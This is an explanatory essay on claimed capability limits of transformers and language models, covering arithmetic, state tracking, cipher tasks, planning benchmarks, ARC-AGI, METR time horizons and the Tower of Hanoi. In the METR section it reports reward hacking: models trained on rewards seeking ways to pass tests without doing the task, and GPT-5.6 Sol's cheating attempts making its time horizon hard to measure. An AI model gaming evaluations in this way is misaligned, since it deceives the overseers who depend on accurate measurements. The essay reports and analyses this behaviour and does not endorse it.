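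*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) suggests that transformers fail at multiplication because of how they are trained. It compares two transformers. One had ordinary training on questions and answers, and failed. The other was first trained with the working written out, which the researchers then removed bit by bit until only the question and answer were left. It learned to multiply without writing any steps. The researchers examined both networks and found that only the successful one had learned which distant digits to combine. They also steered training towards those connections without showing any working, and this gave perfect accuracy.

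Carrying is probably the hardest part of multiplication. The carry is never more than 1 when adding two numbers, but the middle column in a product of two four-digit numbers can reach 4 × 81 = 324 before any incoming carry, so more than 30 can move to the next column and affect several after it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies small transformers trained from scratch on four-digit multiplication without written intermediate steps, and reports that separators make carrying learnable.

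Written steps help only if they are small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's working on 983 × 43. The model split the problem into six simpler products and got all six right, but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format made it add all the products in one step, and models trained this way got no multi-digit multiplication entirely right. Writing a running total after each product would have split that addition into easy steps.

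It is less clear how well the leading models multiply today. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* calls multi-digit multiplication brittle even for them, but the work it cites is from 2019 and 2025. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* says that some recent commercial models can do it but may be using tools. If a model passes the numbers to a calculator, the result is not evidence about what its network can compute, but it is just as useful to someone who only needs the answer.

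### Tracking changes in 2026

Recent tests of state tracking, the general name for tasks like the cups, have had mixed results. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the shuffling task into a computer program that prints some of its variables from time to time, so that networks could learn it by predicting the next token. Suitable recurrent networks learned it, but transformers still failed. The printouts are a little like written steps, but the program determines when they appear, and the transformer has to track the changes between them on its own.

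*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests already-trained models, including leading commercial ones, on problems at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable never changes once it has a value. At the second, a new value can replace the old one, and at the third, the new value can depend on the old one. Only the fourth includes problems as hard as the five cups. None of the models could reliably solve problems at the third level. The one-pass theorem can't explain this, because those problems are in TC<sup>0</sup>.

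Some models do much better when they can reason at length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps between occupants. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one. Five documents are a small sample, but a perfect score is unlikely to be luck, so a list of 1,000 swaps is not too long for those three models.

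Writing out steps also creates a new source of error, because the model has to find its place in the list each time. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) compares several formats for the steps on the five-object task. In one version of the task, each swap has a 90 percent chance of repeating the previous one, which makes it easy for the model to lose its place.

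*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* takes another approach, using the language model to read the events and a separate exact component to track the result. Language models usually understand a single event correctly but make mistakes when they combine many. An ordinary program can do the tracking in a few lines, without mistakes, however many events there are.

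## Language models as next-word predictors

The most direct modern examples of inferring a limit from an original purpose are arguments that start from next-token prediction, the task developers first train a language model to do, whereas the proofs about transformers start from how the network is built. Some researchers used the training task only to predict which problems would be harder for a model. Their predictions have lasted better than claims that next-word predictors could never do a certain thing.

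### The teleological approach

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that researchers should look for a language model's weak spots by asking what problem it was trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. Researchers more often give models tests designed for people, such as school exams, but those can miss weaknesses that people don't have.

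A standard language model has to predict the next word of text from the internet using a transformer. It does this by learning how often words and sequences of words occur together online. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that three probabilities would affect its accuracy, even on tasks with only one right answer:

- the probability of the task, meaning how often text online illustrates it
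- the probability of the output, meaning how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text
- the probability of the input, meaning how likely the question is as a piece of text

They compare the expected faults to human back pain. Our skeleton evolved for walking on four legs, and walking upright strains it. Exaptation likewise leaves traces of the old use in the new one.

Original purpose is better evidence of capability limits for language models than it was for the steam engine. An engineer who builds a pump may choose parts that can do much more than pump, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network to the training task. But next-word prediction involves many other tasks. For example, a model practises arithmetic when it has to continue "17 + 34 =" and summarising when it has to continue "In summary".

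### One letter in a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, which puzzle forums use to hide spoilers and call rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". To decode it, one moves each letter back 13 places:

| Coded letter | p | u | n | a | g | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 places back | c | h | a | n | t | e | d |

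McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a coded version of the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 decoded everything correctly except "chanted", which it wrote as "changed". This one-letter error turned an odd sentence into an ordinary one. On sentences built like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* explains such errors with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is proportional to

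P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't affect the result. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose the network gives "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.02, and that "changed" is 100 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "changed", so the wrong word gets 69 percent of the probability.

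The same reasoning applies to rare tasks. If the training text contains few examples of a task, the network's estimates of fit are less accurate, and common phrases influence the answer more.

### The eleven tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, forming acronyms, swapping articles with the words before them, reversing a list, sorting a list, counting words, multiplying, applying a linear function, and giving the birthdays of public figures. Most of these have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words or numbers.

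The test used three sets of 100 sentences to vary the probability of the output. The first set came from a news site, the second replaced some words with unlikely ones, and the third then shuffled the words, giving sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the unlikely ones.

| What varied | Task | GPT-4, likely or common version | GPT-4, unlikely or rare version |
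|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Pig Latin moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". The two versions in the table differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel.

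The effect of task frequency was clearest in shift ciphers. The most common shifts in a large collection of web text were 13, 1 and 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at each of these shifts, and under 3 percent at every other shift. A shift of 13 has another advantage, because moving 13 places in either direction gives the same letter, so a model can't choose the wrong direction. Shifts of 1 and 3 lack this advantage, so frequency is the better explanation. When GPT-4 failed at a rare shift, it often produced a well-known saying. For example, it decoded one message about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

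The probability of the input mattered much less, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. The exception was the birthday task, where a model can give the answer only if the training text contained it.

"Embers of Autoregression" makes predictions of the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", where LLMs are large language models, and does not claim a limit on what these models can do. The researchers could therefore use plain prompts, whereas showing that a model can't do something would have required trying every way of asking. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step on the ciphers, its scores rose, but it still did better on likely sentences and common shifts. A version of GPT-4 that could run computer code did much better on their tasks, which they said their approach would predict.

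The experiments are good evidence that these probabilities matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely outputs, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to a September 2024 preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

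The output effect remained. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely, on all four tasks where this was tested.

The task effect shrank greatly. Earlier models had been far worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9 and 100 percent on the two versions. Scores that high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with less likely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Even where accuracy was almost equal, as with the acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version.

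They think o1 behaves this way because it was probably trained both to predict text and to reason, so it should have the strengths of a reasoning system and the habits of a text predictor. This is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to refute, since either result would have fitted one of the two kinds of training. A sharper prediction would include the expected size of each effect.

### Newer models

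Simple character tasks have become much easier for models that reason. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, whose combined accuracy rose from 80.3 percent without reasoning to 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors either way. The test had only five items, so it is weak evidence about rarer or longer words.

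Rare tasks also become easier as models grow. Researchers usually can't control how often a task appears in training text, but in an experiment described in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), they inserted examples of a special task at chosen frequencies and trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. Because the researchers set the frequency themselves, the experiment supports the claim that frequency matters. It also shows that the frequency a model needs depends on the model's size.

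Programming languages provide a more demanding test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 programming problems in Python and in five deliberately strange languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, labels about 340 times as many projects with Python as with Brainfuck. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11 percent in any of the strange languages. Rarity only partly explains the gap, because human programmers also find these languages hard.

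The models did far better once they could use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models run and correct their programs and submit up to three attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64. They mostly wrote Python programs that printed the Brainfuck programs. When the researchers forbade this, the scores fell to 29 and 27.

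In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 solved only 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without tools. Being able to run and correct its programs seems to explain part of the improvement, and using Python most of the rest. Writing the rare language directly was still hard, and the models avoided doing so by using a common one.

Recent results still resemble the older ones most closely on counting. McCoy and colleagues had found that models counting the words in a list were often more accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten, since round numbers are common in text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They recorded the length up to which each model usually gave the exact number. The median was 50 and the highest was 627. Beyond these lengths, accuracy collapsed quickly,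 and many of the wrong answers were round numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100.

Reasoning did not help models count identical items. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero, although the reasoning versions typically used 224 times as many tokens. They explain that a written note is useful only if the model can find its place again, and identical items provide no landmarks. On this account, much of the difficulty is that models lose their place, and they favor round numbers once they have lost count. Next-word prediction may therefore better explain which wrong answer a model gives than why it miscounts. No proof about what a transformer can do in a single pass rules out counting at these lengths.

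### Form and meaning

In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. They defined form as the visible or audible part of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They reasoned that such a system can't learn this relation because its training data contain only one side of it.

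They illustrated this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. Then the person at the other end reports being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller argued that it couldn't give useful advice.

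Bender and Koller's argument is mostly about understanding, which is hard to test by performance, but they also made a claim about ability. In an appendix, they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By the time their paper came out in July 2020, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, a much larger model trained on text alone, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples, so GPT-2's failure did not reflect a limit on pure language models in general.

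This doesn't refute their main argument, since one can add correctly without knowing what the numbers refer to. But they explicitly limit it to systems that learn only from form. A model rewarded for correct answers or working programs also learns from something other than form, so the argument as stated doesn't cover it.

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that text may be harder to predict than to write. Suppose someone writes a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", they only have to multiply 89 by 97. To predict what follows "8,633", a model has to factorise it. Similarly, a scientist can write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to predict the result from a description of the experiment.

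Predicting text perfectly would therefore take more ability than writing it, and the training task does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote its training data. Yudkowsky did not claim that models reach perfect prediction, and he said they obviously would not factorise large numbers. His argument is a good reply to the claim that a predictor can only imitate, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce the abilities good prediction would need.

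### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind the postcode-reading network of 1989, based his objection on how language models produce text. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
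|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepted that better training could reduce e, the probability of an error at each token, but argued that it could never remove the problem. He inferred this limit from the models' present design, and said that overcoming it would require models that weren't autoregressive.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that a single error makes the final answer wrong. In a proof or a program, a model can often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If it repairs a share c of its errors, its effective error rate is e × (1 − c). With an error rate of 1 percent per token and 99 percent of errors repaired, the effective rate is 0.01 percent, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent.

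Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) similarly reply in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a model may learn to predict each step very accurately and still fail to carry out a long plan. In that case, a separate procedure that checks each step and backtracks after an error could recover the plan.

How well models correct themselves is an empirical question. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models to reconsider their first answers. For two fairly small models working on mathematics problems, a model's initial uncertainty had little relation to whether its second answer was right. A model's uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to when it should try again.

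### A failure that begins in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan think a deeper problem affects what a model learns in the first place. In ordinary next-token training, called teacher-forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, regardless of what it would have written itself. This can teach the model a shortcut that works only when it is given the correct preceding tokens.

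They demonstrated this with a simple route-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. It receives the links in random order. For example:

- links: 4→8, 7→3, 12→5, 9→4, 7→9, 3→12
- start: 7
- goal: 8
- correct answer: 7, 9, 4, 8

The easy method is to work backwards from 8. Only 4 leads to 8, only 9 leads to 4, and only 7 leads to 9. But during training, a model can predict most of the answer without this method. When it has to predict the 4, it has already been given 7 and 9, so it can look up the link that begins with 9. It can predict the 8 in the same way.

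Only the first step, from 7 to either 3 or 9, then requires planning. Once the model has learned the shortcut, training on the later steps no longer helps it learn to work backwards. It would have to learn the whole backward search from feedback on the first step alone, and a search with one error usually does no better at choosing that step than a random guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a state-space model on up to 200,000 examples. All three fit the training examples perfectly. On new examples of the same kind, they chose the first step roughly at random, so with five paths they chose correctly about a fifth of the time. Rarity can't explain this failure, since the models had seen the task many times, and the three factors of McCoy and colleagues would not have predicted it.

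Two changes to the training confirmed the cause. When the models had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch could learn the task. The other change replaced the correct earlier tokens with blanks so that the models couldn't use the shortcut. In most cases they then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned these and solved new examples too.

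This is strong evidence that teacher-forcing can prevent a network from learning something it is able to represent. It is much less clear how often this matters outside such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it could make models bad at planning stories. They also note that their task doesn't let the model write out any working before the first step. A model that first wrote out the path backwards would face only easy steps.

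### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning changes the conditions that several of these arguments assume. The model writes its own attempt, so it has no correct beginning to copy from, and it practises continuing after its own mistakes, which it never does under teacher-forcing. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) notes that much of this training uses mathematics and coding problems because their answers can be checked, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing that behaviour resembling thinking can emerge from such training.

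A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, so LeCun's formula still applies to it if its errors go uncorrected. It usually starts from a network already trained to predict text, which is probably why o1 kept some of the old patterns. Reinforcement learning mainly weakens the case for inferring a model's limits from its original training task, because that task is no longer the only one that shaped its weights.

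Training a model on rewards may also introduce new faults. The teleological approach suggests that such a model will look for ways to pass a test without doing the task. This problem has made it difficult to measure how long a task the newest models can handle.

### Measured task lengths

METR, a nonprofit research group, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time skilled people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is measured in human working time, not how long the agent runs.

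These figures allow a rough test of LeCun's argument. If a model made an uncorrected error on 1 percent of tokens, half of its answers would be wrong by the 69th token, only a few sentences in. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, at 162 minutes, with a likely range of 75 to 350. Programs that take a person that long to write are usually far longer than 69 tokens, so the models must either make errors on far fewer than 1 percent of tokens or correct most of the errors they make. The horizons can't show which, because they are based only on whether the whole task succeeded.

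LeCun's formula does better as a description of how any one model's success falls with length. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success on a task of length t is

2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where h is its 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in 2025 that a curve of this kind fitted METR's early results fairly well. It implies that the task length for 80 percent success is about a third of the length for 50 percent.

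The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has been wider than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 52 minutes, but the measured figure was about 32. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, was first measured at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%, where the formula gives 93 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, a pattern that a single error rate can't describe. The gaps also depend on the shape of the curve METR fits to its results, and the margins of error are large.

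The figures for 2026 are harder still to interpret. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended on how it scored attempts to cheat:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

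METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The lengths of the long tasks behind such figures are also uncertain. When METR revised its method in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take.

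By the lowest figure for Sol, the horizon grew about fourfold in seven months. If failures occurred at a constant rate, that rate would have fallen by about three quarters. This estimate is rough because the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap slightly and METR changed its set of tasks in between. Still, nothing in the longer trend suggests that e is stuck at a level that makes long tasks impossible.

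Compounding errors remain a practical problem for anyone who needs reliable work. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, that is about ten minutes.

LeCun's broader argument against language models doesn't depend on the formula. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how their surroundings will change. He still argued then that language models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world, a claim that METR's software tasks don't test.

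## Claimed limits on planning, puzzles and mathematics

Some researchers tied their doubts about language models to particular tests, so later scores are a fairly direct check on those doubts. The best-known cases concern planning, unfamiliar puzzles, very long puzzles and research mathematics. By September 2026, the leading models had done well on tests of all of these except very long puzzles. The doubters' best reply is that a high score does not prove a model has the general ability the test is meant to measure.

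### Planning

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the usual example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. If block A sits on block B and the goal is B on A, the solver first has to put A on the table.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, wrote in a post for Communications of the ACM that "nothing in the training and use of LLMs" suggested they could do principled reasoning. This was partly an inference from the models' task of predicting the next word. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) made the more precise claim that autoregressive models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The words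 "by themselves" matter because the paper also proposed pairing a language model with outside programs that check its plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues' main theoretical argument was that a model takes the same time over each token however hard the question is, so it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". That follows only if the model can't write out extra steps for harder questions. They anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they said that anyone who adds a chain of thought, or trains a model on written-out steps, is changing the nature of the prompt or the training.

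The group also had results from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests it had introduced. The most-used part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names of the objects and actions. The disguise doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, so a model that does much worse on the disguised version is probably relying on familiar words.

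*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 preview with standard models within about a week of the model's release.

| Test | Best standard model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | under 5% | 52.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld with random names | 0% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 to 40 steps | not given | 23.6% |
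| Recognising that a problem has no solution | about 0% | 27% |

The o1 results were a large but uneven improvement. The model also began to call some solvable problems impossible, in 11.5 percent of cases when the names were random. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, while an ordinary planner on a personal computer solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that o1-preview did better still when an outside program checked its plans, an approach the group had recommended for standard models.

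The group's account of reasoning models then changed. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models, which left the claim about standard models intact. By 2025 DeepSeek had published its training method for a similar model, R1. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) stressed that such a model has the same architecture as any other language model. They called reasoning models "better generators" of guesses and described reinforcement learning, in which a checking program decides which answers to reward, as compiling reasoning into retrieval.

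This is a fair point about training, which does use the kind of outside check they had said was necessary. But the finished model works without the checker. If reasoning models are a new kind of system, the 2024 claim still holds, but only for older models. If they are ordinary autoregressive models with different weights, the claim as worded is false once they plan well on their own.

There is good evidence that some large language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. A separate program checked every plan.

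| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best ordinary planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise. For example, it could identify the box-pushing game Sokoban from a problem's structure alone. Some of its success may therefore come from having seen similar problems in training. However, on the four domains it never recognised, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by only 7, from 141 to 134.

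The comparison also favored the models because they ran on banks of GPUs, while each ordinary planner had a single processor core and 30 minutes per problem. Gemini still did much worse than the planners in some domains. In one about planetary rovers, it solved 16 problems, while the ordinary planner that did best overall solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that ordinary planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest one.

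The 2024 claim was therefore roughly right about standard models, since GPT-4.1, from 2025, still solved almost nothing on the harder test. Training for reasoning, which the footnote had set aside, lifted the limit within the same line of models.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that language models have mostly recalled what they learned in training instead of adapting to new tasks. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests, describes the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

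Chollet's claim was about the models of the time. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had not seen. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026.

It is unclear how much adapting that score reflects. A developer who knows the format can produce many similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third set, warns that even carefully built collections of fixed puzzles become vulnerable to this kind of training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found models using "surface-level" shortcuts to solve similar visual puzzles.

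ARC-AGI-3 therefore replaced the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent.

Before the release, the foundation expected that action efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It thought a model might eventually finish the games but would need far more trial and error than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this expectation proved wrong within six months. In one of two test set-ups, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many.

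### Two harnesses, two scores

A language model needs additional software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each new state of the game, passes the model's moves back, and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model writes and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

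| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the earlier reasoning made more difference than any setting for how long the model reasons. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Under the official harness, it had to work out the game afresh at every move. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it.

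Neither score is definitive. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a fully general system should succeed with it. The adapter is closer to how people play, since people remember their earlier moves. It also gives the model no information about particular games, so it cannot have supplied the answers.

On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, a very large gain. Many reports mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself.

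So the low scores of early 2026 reflected both weaker models and a test set-up that withheld their memory. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models and their standard counterparts on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations as their non-thinking counterparts".

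One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it:

moves for n disks = 2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

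Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes, for illustration, that a move takes 10 tokens to write and that a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong without correcting it.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | effectively none |

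Models can produce only a limited amount of output. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the planning tests, the limit on reasoning was 65,536 tokens. On these assumptions, the full list of moves for 12 disks would fit within a limit of that size, but the list for 13 would not. A model asked to list every move for 15 disks would fail even if its method were correct.

This was one of the main objections in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which says that evaluations should "distinguish reasoning from typing". It also objects that Apple included unsolvable puzzles and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. The human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the objections regardless of who wrote them.

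The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves. That avoids the output limit, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce the program from memory.

The last column of the table applies LeCun's formula for compounding errors. Even with a constant error rate, scores fall from near perfect to near zero over a few extra disks. A sudden collapse on a graph of scores therefore does not show that the model stops understanding the puzzle at a certain size.

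A Spanish team repeated part of the work. According to The Decoder, models struggled most with moderately hard puzzles, such as a river crossing with five pairs of people, which has few correct solutions. They often did better on much larger puzzles with many solutions. The team rejected the claim that reasoning models fundamentally cannot reason in general ways, but agreed that the models plan poorly over long stretches.

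Several of Apple's findings still stand despite the replies. The output limit cannot explain why models failed on short puzzles or why standard models matched reasoning models on the easiest ones. Quanta Magazine mentions evidence that reasoning models can fail even when they have the right procedure and enough computing time to follow it. Whatever its cause, that is a serious fault for someone who needs a procedure carried out reliably.

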